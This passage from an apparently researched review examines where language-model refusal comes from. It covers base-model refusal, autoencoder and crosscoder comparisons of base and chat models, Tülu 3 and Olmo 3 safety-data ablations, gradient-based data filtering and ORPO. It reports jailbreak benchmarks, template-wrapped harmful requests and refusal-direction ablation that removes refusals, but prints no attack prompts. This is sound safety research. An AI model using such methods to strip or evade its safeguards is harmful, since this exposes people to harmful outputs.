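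Kissane and colleagues advised against putting much weight on the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. Results also vary across open models. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports little refusal from the base checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B. Maini and colleagues attacked their base models before instruction tuning, using harmful requests rewritten as passages for the model to complete. The attacks succeeded 44 percent of the time against the standard model and 11 percent against the one trained with their full set of safety measures. These rates don't measure how often the models refused, because a harmless or garbled completion counts as a failed attack even if the model never declines.

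Format still matters after fine-tuning. Šekrst gave OLMo 2's post-trained checkpoints the same questions with and without chat markers. The models referred to themselves as AIs in 31 to 34 percent of answers with the markers, but in only 5 to 7 percent without them. Fine-tuning had linked much of this behavior to the format that marks an assistant's turn. In a base model, that link has to come from what the training text associates with the word "assistant".

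Some replies took this as the whole explanation. They argued that a base model continues a document, and that a refusal is a likely next line when the document shows an assistant receiving a criminal instruction. One commenter added that a model would probably portray a "henchman" as having fewer scruples. If so, changing the label from "assistant" to "henchman" should lower the refusal rate without changing what the model knows about harm, but nobody in the discussion reported trying it.

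## Whether fine-tuning reuses features the base model already had

A base model's refusal rate depends too much on the prompt to show how much fine-tuning has to add, so researchers have compared the internals of base models and their chat versions. Fine-tuning might produce refusals by making harmful requests activate features the base model already had, or it might build new features. An intervention on one small Gemma model supports reuse. In two other comparisons, researchers reported refusal directions or features that the base model seems to lack, but much of the disagreement comes from the methods' different criteria for treating two features as the same.

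### Autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation by a sum of features. Each feature has a fixed direction $d_j$ and, on any given token, a strength $z_j$ of zero or more:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $b$ is a constant offset. Training makes the sum as close to $h$ as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Because of this limit, each feature tends to respond to something recognizable, such as Python code.

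To compare two models, researchers can run the same text through both and pass both sets of activations through one autoencoder. Suppose that one of its features responds to warnings about danger, with these invented strengths:

| Text | Strength in the base model | Strength in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| A safety leaflet about cleaning products | 6 | 6 |
| A request for help with a burglary | 0 | 7 |
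| A cake recipe | 0 | 0 |

The feature has the same direction in both models and still responds to the leaflet. After fine-tuning, the burglary request also activates it, so fine-tuning has reused an existing feature. If the request had instead activated a direction that the base model never used on any text, fine-tuning would have created a new feature.

A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each feature has a single strength $f_j$, shared by the two models, but a separate direction in each:

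$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature's base direction has a length near zero, the feature contributes nothing to the base model, and researchers class it as chat-only.

A crosscoder can't represent the warning feature in the table as one feature because the two models share a single strength for each feature, and the strength on the burglary request would have to be 0 in the base model and 7 in the chat model. It would naturally use a shared feature for the leaflet and a chat-only feature for the burglary request, both with the same direction in the chat model. A crosscoder can therefore report a chat-only feature even when fine-tuning has only put an existing direction to a new use.

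### Base autoencoders on chat models

If fine-tuning built many new features, an autoencoder trained on the base model should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024). Their base-model autoencoders worked well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different. They concluded that base and chat activations are often very similar.

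Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once, on the base models' activations for web text. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the share of variance the autoencoders failed to explain by about 5 percent, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent, so most of the increase came from the change of text. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

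They then tested whether the base autoencoder could reconstruct chat activations just because they were similar to the base model's. On 13 to 17 percent of web-text tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base autoencoder still reconstructed the chat activations on those tokens, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the error of using the base model's activation as a guess. It used a different selection of features for each model. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, for example, a ratio of 0.25 would mean they shared 40.

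Galichin and colleagues call this change feature drift, and they argue that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. The low overlap is less surprising given that they selected tokens on which the two models' activations differed. Good average reconstruction doesn't rule out a few new features. A feature that fired only at the end of harmful requests would hardly affect an average over millions of tokens of web text, so refusal needs to be tested separately.

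### Features that come to fire on harmful instructions

Galichin and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and the autoencoder from its base version. They measured how much more strongly each feature responded to harmful instructions than to harmless ones, just before the answer begins, and ranked the features separately for the base and chat models. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. The other 59 on the chat model's list were already in the base model's dictionary, but they ranked in the top 64 only in the chat model.

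Galichin and colleagues selected these features by rank and did not interpret them, so the features may originally have represented warnings, crime, or something with no obvious link to harm.

To test whether the features mattered, the team combined the 64 features in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. Ablating the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as low as ablating the refusal direction itself did. Adding it made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts. The approximation built from the base model's list had much less effect, leaving about 70 percent of answers safe when ablated and causing refusals on fewer than 5 percent of harmless prompts when added.

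This is good evidence that directions already in the base model can control refusal in the chat model, but it doesn't show that they make up the whole mechanism. The more successful approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured only about a quarter ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$) of that direction's squared length. The rest could be weaker base features or something new. Matching the refusal direction's effect doesn't settle this, because Joad and colleagues found that clearly different directions can have much the same effect on refusal rates.

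The prompts also differed, since the chat model received its usual conversation format and the base model received only the instruction and a line break. The larger Gemma 2 9B base model refuses when the prompt labels the speakers, although Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent in base models. Some of the 59 features may therefore have risen in the ranking because the prompt looked like a conversation. Giving the base model the same labels would separate the effect of the format from the effect of fine-tuning.

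The missing three quarters may be partly due to the text used to train the autoencoder. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024) trained four autoencoders on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one for each pairing of model (base or chat) with text (web text or chat conversations). They then used each autoencoder to reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. The one trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed it better than the one trained on the chat model with web text. Of the two trained on the chat model, the web-text autoencoder needed more than 32 features to outperform a single feature from the conversation autoencoder.

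Their explanation is that harmful instructions are rare on the web, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features doesn't learn one for them. The autoencoder trained on web text had a broad feature for mentions of harm, while the one trained on conversations had a feature that fired at the end of harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues trained their base autoencoders on web text, so they may have underestimated how much of the refusal direction the base model's features could supply. The Qwen result comes from one very small model with one autoencoder per condition.

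### The refusal direction changes while knowledge persists

Du and colleagues compared base and chat models without using autoencoders and found that refusal changed much more than knowledge did. They located knowledge using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran a model on the false statement but replaced one activation with the corresponding one from the true statement. If the answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", that activation carried relevant information.

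The resulting maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Activations from the base model almost always worked when Du and colleagues inserted them into the chat model, but the reverse often failed. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. The direction that separates true from false statements also persisted. A classifier built from the base model's direction was about as accurate on the Instruct model's activations as one built from the Instruct model's own direction, differing by less than 4 percentage points.

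The refusal direction did not persist in the same way. In the Llama models, the base version had a very low cosine with the chat version. Du and colleagues also tested whether a base model's direction could control refusals in the corresponding chat model:

| Chat model | Harmful prompts refused, no intervention | After ablating its own direction | After ablating the base direction | Harmless prompts refused after adding its own direction | After adding the base direction |
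|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions from base models transfer poorly to chat models. That is right for Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen, ablating the base model's direction worked nearly as well as ablating the chat model's own. Qwen's pretraining included instruction data, so fine-tuning may have had less to change.

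The method may explain part of the contrast between truth and refusal. For truth in the Llama models, Du and colleagues used the same statements, layer and token position throughout. For refusal, they gave the models different conversation formats and chose the most effective token position for each model, which was four tokens from the end in the base model and the last token in Instruct. The method can't explain the whole contrast, because the two Gemma models had similar formats and the same layer and position, yet the base direction still had little effect.

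The refusal direction can change without fine-tuning creating new features, because it depends on which features fire on harmful prompts. Suppose those prompts activate only a feature with direction (1, 0) in the base model and only one with direction (0, 1) in the chat model. The two refusal directions then have a cosine similarity of 0, even if both features existed before fine-tuning. A shift in which existing features fire would therefore produce the kind of change that Du and colleagues observed.

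Another of their results gives this reading some support. They took a refusal direction from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which a different team had trained from the same Llama base model that Meta used for Instruct. Adding the direction to Instruct made it refuse 98 percent of harmless prompts, and ablating it cut refusals of harmful prompts to 36 percent. Training by two teams on different data had thus produced partly interchangeable directions. Both training runs could have drawn on the same features in the base model, though similar refusal examples in the two datasets might have had the same effect.

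### Features specific to the chat model

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that only the chat model has. Its main comparison used the same pair of Gemma 2 2B models as the refusal experiment in *Feature Drift*, so the choice of model can't explain why the two studies emphasize opposite conclusions.

The usual crosscoder greatly exaggerates how many features are new in the chat model. Its training penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the summed lengths of its two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. A shared feature with strength 3 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Splitting it into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature gives the same penalty, 3 + 3 = 6, so the penalty doesn't favor keeping it whole. The penalty can also shrink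 a weak base direction to zero, which makes a shared feature look chat-only. This crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, but 67 percent of them failed a check for whether the base model's activations really lacked them.

Minder and colleagues then used a version that instead limits the number of active features. Under that limit, splitting a feature takes up two of the allowed places instead of one. With this version, they found 134 chat-only features, only one of which failed the check.

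At least five of the 134 features relate to refusal. One fired on a question about building a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another fired on the remark but not the question. Two responded more broadly to sensitive or harmful messages, and the fifth fired after the model had already refused. When Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese, strengthening the bomb-question feature made it mention safety and say that it could not provide instructions. Strengthening the hostile-remark feature made it warn about stereotypes. Both times the model then discussed cheese-making, so neither feature produced a complete refusal.

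These features fit Joad and colleagues' finding that refusal has several specialized parts, but it is less clear that fine-tuning created them. The check uses only text on which a feature fires, so the warning feature's response to the burglary request would count as chat-specific even though the base model uses the same direction for leaflets. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires in new contexts.

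The usual crosscoder also showed signs of reuse. It had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction, and in 60 percent of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts. In the improved crosscoder, however, none of the 134 chat-only features closely matched any feature that the base model used. This is evidence against the simplest form of reuse, in which fine-tuning gives one old feature a new function, but a chat-only feature could still combine several old ones.

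The number of new features found also depends on the tool. Minder and colleagues, using their improved crosscoder, found none in a model fine-tuned on medical text or in one trained further on reasoning. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. That type of crosscoder found a relevant feature in at most five of them, while a new design with space reserved for differences found one in all ten. A count of zero may therefore mean only that the tool missed something.

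*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reserves features for each model and reports a mechanism for refusing copyright requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The paper compares models with different architectures, so the mechanism could have come from either pretraining or fine-tuning.

### Telling reuse from new construction

The word "reuse" covers two possibilities, and the methods respond to them differently:

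| Effect of fine-tuning | Base autoencoder applied to the chat model | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| An old feature fires on new inputs | Reconstructs the activation with that feature | Reports a chat-only feature that has a close match in the base model |
| Several old features fire in a new combination | Reconstructs the activation with several features | May report a chat-only feature with no close match |
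| A new direction appears | Leaves part of the activation unexplained | Reports a chat-only feature with no close match |

The improved crosscoder's results fit either of the last two rows. Researchers might disagree about whether a new combination of old features counts as reuse or as a new feature. Autoencoders don't provide a neutral standard, because two trained on the same model from different random starting points can divide its activations into different features.

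Researchers could test for reuse by trying to reconstruct Minder and colleagues' five refusal features from the base model's features, using an autoencoder trained on conversations. A large unexplained remainder would suggest that fine-tuning created something new, especially if ablating only the remainder stopped refusals. Researchers would also need to find out what the features used in the reconstruction do in the base model, since a working feature for danger or prohibition would be stronger evidence of reuse than a direction that happens to be available.

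Rebuilding the chat model's behavior from the base model's features would be even more convincing. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* does this for reasoning models. It steers a base model along directions for particular reasoning behaviors, uses a classifier to decide when to apply each one, and measures how much of the reasoning model's performance this recovers. The equivalent experiment for refusal would steer a base model along directions taken only from its own features, with a rule for when to apply them. If the steered model refused the same requests as the chat model, fine-tuning would have needed to add little more than the rule.

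So far, the causal evidence for reuse comes from one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model, and the five refusal features come from another layer of the same model. Du and colleagues tested refusal in three model families, but in no model larger than 9 billion parameters. All three studies compare base models with models that have finished at least one stage of fine-tuning, so they can't show which training examples made harmful requests activate these features.

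## Tülu 3: what supervised safety examples add and later stages take away

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 without its safety examples to find out what they contribute. The retrained model lost a good part of the original's safety score but kept most of it. They also published the safety score after every training stage for three model sizes. At each size, the final model scored lower than it had right after SFT.

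### The safety examples and the safety score

About 12 percent of the 939,344 prompts in the SFT mixture come from three safety datasets. CoCoNot supplies 10,983 prompts that a model shouldn't simply comply with. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, have no definite answer, ask for something the model can't do, or treat it as a person. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 prompts each. Both include plain requests and adversarial ones, which disguise what they ask for, and either type can be harmful or harmless.

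GPT-4o wrote some of the refusals in these datasets. Lambert and colleagues used it to replace the original answers in WildGuardMix because those came from a weaker model. Safety prompts also make up about 15 percent of the 425,145 candidate prompts for the next stage, preference optimization.

The safety score is the average of six tests, with WildGuard deciding whether each answer is a refusal:

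| Test | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 | Plainly worded harmful requests, including requests for copyrighted text |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | Plain requests (55%) and disguised ones (45%) |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Harmful requests disguised in 13 different ways |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 | HarmBench requests inside templates that people have used to get around refusals |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,210 | Disguised requests, 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless |
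| XSTest | 450 | 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them |

Each test has the same weight, so the 300 prompts in Do-Anything-Now affect the score as much as the 2,210 in WildJailbreakTest.

### Training without the safety examples

Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on the 8-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time:

| SFT data | Safety score | Mean of the 11 other tests |
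|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 93.1 | 57.1 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 56.5 |
| Without WildChat (general conversations) | 95.2 | 55.6 |
| Without synthetic "persona" tasks | 93.9 | 55.3 |
| Without math data | 93.5 | 55.0 |

Only removing the safety data lowered the safety score. The share of wrong responses rose from 6.9 to 25.3 percent. No score on the other tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning, math, coding and instruction-following, fell by more than two points. Lambert and colleagues describe the safety data as largely "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it changes safety behavior and little else.

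This is good evidence that safety examples cause refusals, but a score of 74.7 is still close to the 75.2 scored by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model.

Part of the 74.7 is credit for answering harmless prompts on XSTest and WildJailbreakTest, but this credit can't explain most of the score. A model that answered every request would get 56 percent on XSTest and either 10 or 50 percent on WildJailbreakTest, depending on whether the scoring pools all the prompts or averages the scores for harmful and harmless prompts. It would get zero on the other four tests, so its overall safety score would be between 11 and 18. So even if the model without safety data answered every harmless prompt, it must have earned roughly 70 percent of the credit available for refusing harmful ones.

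Those refusals could have more than one source. Pretraining is an obvious candidate, since Du and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 8B base model already refused 21 percent of plainly harmful requests. Learning to act as an assistant might have strengthened that tendency without any examples of refusal, much as a short description of an assistant made Pythia refuse far more often. The model may also have seen examples of refusal, because removing the three safety datasets doesn't remove every refusal from the mixture.

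### Refusals hidden in general chat data

The most likely place to find such refusals is WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Tülu 3 uses 100,000 prompts from the part that GPT-4 answered. Users sometimes ask for harmful things, and GPT-4 would have declined many of those requests, so its answers probably include unlabeled safety examples.

There is indirect evidence that WildChat contains harmful requests. When Lambert and colleagues checked their training data for test questions, they found that 54 percent of the Do-Anything-Now test prompts overlapped substantially with prompts in WildChat. They removed the matching conversations, about 5 percent of the dataset, but there is no reason to think that these included all of the users' harmful requests.

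A later analysis of the same data had a similar result. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, had a language model grade every Tülu 3 example for unsafe content. The worst-graded fifth of the mixture included 28 percent of the WildChat examples, compared with about 15 or 16 percent of the examples in most of the math and coding sets.

Lambert and colleagues filtered out answers that contained information about models or their developers. This filter would catch a refusal that mentions OpenAI, but not "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Šekrst's phrase counts show that many stock assistant phrases remained after filtering, but they don't show which dataset the phrases came from.

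Removing WildChat raised the safety score by two points, which is odd if WildChat teaches refusal. The larger share of safety examples in the remaining data seems unlikely to explain much of the increase, because math prompts are over a third of the mixture and removing the math data raised the score by only 0.4. WildChat may teach the model both to refuse, through GPT-4's refusals, and to comply, through its many obliging answers to messy or borderline requests. With 110,983 safety prompts in the mixture, a few thousand extra refusals would add little, and the obliging answers could have the larger effect. Without the safety prompts, the same refusals might matter a great deal. Each removal was also a single training run, so the two-point increase may be partly chance.

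Comparisons with other fine-tuned models suggest that the general data affect safety scores. Lambert and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models that other teams had fine-tuned from Llama 3.0 or 3.1 without preference optimization. RLHFlow SFT V2 scored 43.5 for safety and MAmmoTH2 scored 47.8, while Tülu 3 trained without its safety data scored 74.7. The base models were the same or closely related, so pretraining alone can't account for Tülu 3's score. Either Tülu 3's general data taught the model to refuse some requests, or the other two mixtures suppressed refusals that the base model would otherwise have produced.

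An experiment could separate these explanations by removing the safety datasets and using a refusal detector to delete refusals from the remaining data. If the score stayed near 75, the refusals would have to come from pretraining or from learning the assistant role. A fall toward 45 would suggest that the hidden refusals were responsible. Until someone runs this experiment, the Tülu 3 result shows only that deliberate safety examples account for about 18 points of the score, and the rest of the score does not measure what pretraining contributes.

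The experiment also stopped after SFT. A model trained without safety examples in SFT might have learned to refuse some requests during preference optimization, which also includes safety prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the SFT examples matter to the finished model.

### The score after each stage

With the full mixture, the safety score is highest immediately after SFT:

| Model size | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final model, after RLVR |
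|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Preference optimization (here, DPO) lowered the score by 2 to 6 points at every model size. RLVR, the final stage, had a smaller effect and slightly raised the largest model's score. That model's RLVR stage was also the narrowest, with 75 steps on math problems alone, while the smaller models were also trained on following checkable instructions.

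Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint for its math and instruction-following results, so it could be slightly less safe even though nobody was trying to make the models refuse less. These losses are much smaller than the 18 points that the safety data added, and the final models still score well above Llama 3.1 Instruct on safety at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

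The judge's instructions give one reason to expect safety scores to fall during DPO. They leave out harmlessness and allow a refusal only 3 points out of 5 for honesty. A refusal will usually also score poorly on helpfulness and instruction-following. Changing the judge made little difference in a smaller experiment with 10,000 prompts, where models trained on ratings from five different judges had safety scores between 61.6 and 62.8.

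### Which refusals disappeared

A six-point fall in the average could mean that all six tests fell by six points, or that one fell by 36 and the others stayed the same. The results on the individual tests show that the losses were very uneven:

| Test | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, final | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 70B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
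| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |

The Do-Anything-Now score fell by 26 points at both model sizes, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the average for the smaller model and about 70 percent for the larger one. The score on the sixth test, XSTest, rose slightly between SFT and the final model, which offset a little of the loss.

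HarmBench and Do-Anything-Now draw on the same harmful requests, but Do-Anything-Now places them inside a template. The final 8-billion-parameter model refused about 95 percent of the plain requests but only 62 percent of those inside a template. Later training weakened refusals of the disguised requests and left refusals of the plain ones mostly unchanged. The model may have become worse at recognizing disguised harm, or it may have still recognized the harm but become more willing to follow the template's instructions. Refusal rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

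Even the small loss on plain requests was concentrated in one subject. Lambert and colleagues break down the smaller model's HarmBench results by type of harm:

| Type of harm | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 100.0 | 85.2 | 79.6 |
| General harm | 94.4 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons or drugs | 100.0 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| Cybercrime | 96.2 | 92.3 | 96.2 |
| Illegal activities | 96.2 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
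| Harassment and bullying | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Judging from the percentages, the final model refused 12 fewer HarmBench requests than the SFT model, and misinformation accounts for 11 of them. Changes of one or two refusals in several other categories nearly cancel out. Requests for misinformation are often ordinary writing tasks, such as a persuasive article, but for a false claim, so they may be closest to the tasks that preference optimization rewards a model for completing. However, the numbers are small, and refusals in the same category fell by less than five points on WildGuardTest.

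### The same safety prompts in Olmo 3

Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reuses most of Tülu 3's safety prompts in a newer pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, December 2025) describes two kinds of chat model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
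|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 after 750 steps, 83.6 after 2,300 |

Ettinger and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, whereas Lambert and colleagues always took the most probable token. The changes between stages are therefore more informative than comparisons between the two projects' scores.

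Like Tülu 3, the Instruct models score high after SFT and lose a little in later stages. The Think models start about 25 points lower, although their SFT data include nearly 90,000 of the same safety prompts. The main difference is that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote both the reasoning and the replies for the Think models. A model trained on the answers of a teacher that refuses less often will also refuse less often. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 scored 63.6 on the same evaluation, close to the Think model's 64.8.

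Instruct training then starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and uses about 110,000 safety prompts, mostly the same ones, with answers that contain no reasoning. The score rises by 24 points at the smaller size and 27 at the larger. The answers seem to matter at least as much as the prompts. The comparison is confounded because the rest of the data changed too, and writing out reasoning may itself affect whether a model refuses.

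The Think models also show that later stages don't always reduce refusals. Their safety scores rose during both DPO and reinforcement learning, and the longer run added almost 15 points at the larger size. Ettinger and colleagues highlight that run's gains in math, reasoning and instruction-following and describe most other results as largely unchanged, but they don't explain the rise in safety. Their reinforcement learning covers general chat as well as tasks with checkable answers, so its rewards could affect refusals more directly than Tülu 3's did.

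### Tracing safety losses to individual examples

SFT can reduce refusals as well as add them. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned a chat model on 100 harmless examples selected for their effect on training. Attacks on the model then succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on 100 random examples. In October 2026 Reddy and colleagues built on this work by extending the search for such examples to all of Tülu 3's SFT data.

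Their method compares gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example has one number per weight and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient for a training example $z$, and $g(u)$ the gradient for an unsafe answer $u$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes the loss on $u$ by about

$$\Delta L(u) \approx -\eta\; g(z) \cdot g(u)$$

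Suppose a model had only two weights and $g(u)$ were (2, 1). If an arithmetic problem had the gradient (1, 1), its dot product with $g(u)$ would be 3, so training on the problem would lower the loss on the unsafe answer and make that answer more likely. If a refusal had the gradient (−1, 0), the dot product would be −2, so training on the refusal would make the unsafe answer less likely. A filter that checks only the text would miss the arithmetic problem because the problem contains nothing harmful.

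Reddy and colleagues compared every Tülu 3 example with 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset. To make this practical, they used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the gradients before storing them. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the 20 percent of examples that most closely matched the unsafe answers and called the remainder SafeTulu.

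They trained four models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives, three times each. This table gives the success rate of an automated attack that adds specially tuned text to harmful requests, so lower is better:

| Model | All of Tülu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge model | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
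| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every row, and also did best against a second attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. Reddy and colleagues summarize the improvement as "up to 22%", which is the relative drop from 47.7 to 37.0 percent in the Qwen model. For the largest model, removing examples at random gave nearly half the benefit. The SafeTulu models refused harmless requests about as often as the models trained on all the data, so they didn't become safer simply by refusing more requests overall.

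The gradient method's advantage over the judge is less impressive than it looks. The judge graded examples from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. The judge removed between 15.4 and 15.7 percent of nearly every math, coding and science set, which suggests that most of those removals were random draws among examples with the same grade. When they removed only 10 percent of the data for the Llama 3.2 model, the judge reduced the attack success rate to 35.0 percent and the gradient method reduced it to 33.7 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The gradient method did better than the judge at 20 percent. At 40 percent it no longer improved on the full dataset, and attacks succeeded 39.0 percent of the time, presumably because it had begun to remove examples that supported refusals.

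The filter also removed much of the safety data, including 39 percent of WildJailbreak and 41 percent of WildGuardMix. Safety prompts therefore fell from about 12 percent of the mixture to 9 percent or less, yet attacks succeeded less often. In one example from Reddy and colleagues, the filter removed a bare one-line refusal and kept a refusal that also suggested a legal alternative. Some refusals may be less useful for training than others, or even harmful. The filter may also have flagged some refusals only because they concern the same subjects as the unsafe answers.

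These results measure successful attacks, not refusals. Reddy and colleagues also don't state whether they started from base models or chat versions. With base models, the experiment would show how the data affect refusals as a model first learns them, while with chat versions it would show how well existing refusals survive more training.

Outside the safety data, the filter was 1.7 times as likely as average to remove math solutions in which the model's code had crashed, and about equally likely to remove simple requests to write a Python function. It also removed word problems solved by plain arithmetic more often than problems that required setting up equations. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they present this as a correlation. They haven't tested whether removing only the examples with crashed code, for instance,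 would make a model harder to attack.

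## What preference optimization adds to refusal, and how it can remove it

Tülu 3's safety scores fell by a few points during preference optimization, but other experiments suggest that this stage can strengthen refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways, and the preference method generally left them least likely to comply with harmful requests. Both outcomes are possible because a preference pair teaches a model the difference between two answers. If one answer refuses and the other complies, that difference is refusal, but if both refuse, training can push the model toward compliance.

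### Three ways to train the same base models

Nguyen and colleagues trained three copies of each base model (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B). They trained the first copy with ordinary SFT, the second on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and the third with ORPO, a preference method that needs no earlier SFT stage.

The safety tests used 60 harmful StrongREJECT requests, each in one plain and six disguised versions, and 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers as harmful or not. The over-refusal test used XSTest's 250 safe prompts and a list of phrases to detect refusals.

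| Model | Training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base model) | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base model) | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
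| | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None (base model) | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

The ORPO models gave harmful answers least often in every comparison, although their lead over SFT with reasoning on Qwen's StrongREJECT score is within the margin of error. They also refused fewer harmless prompts than the ordinary SFT models, with a clear difference in Llama and Qwen, so their safety was not simply the result of refusing more of everything. SFT with reasoning refused the fewest harmless prompts in Gemma and Qwen.

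Like other attack success rates, the harmful-answer rates don't measure refusals directly. The results also contain some noise. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

### How ORPO works

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed ORPO to address a weakness of SFT. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers from a set of human comparisons, the rejected answers became more probable too. SFT rewards the example answer but has no term that penalizes any particular bad answer. If a preferred and a rejected answer share a style and much of their vocabulary, training on the preferred one can raise the probability of both.

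ORPO stands for odds ratio preference optimization. It adds a comparison to the SFT loss:

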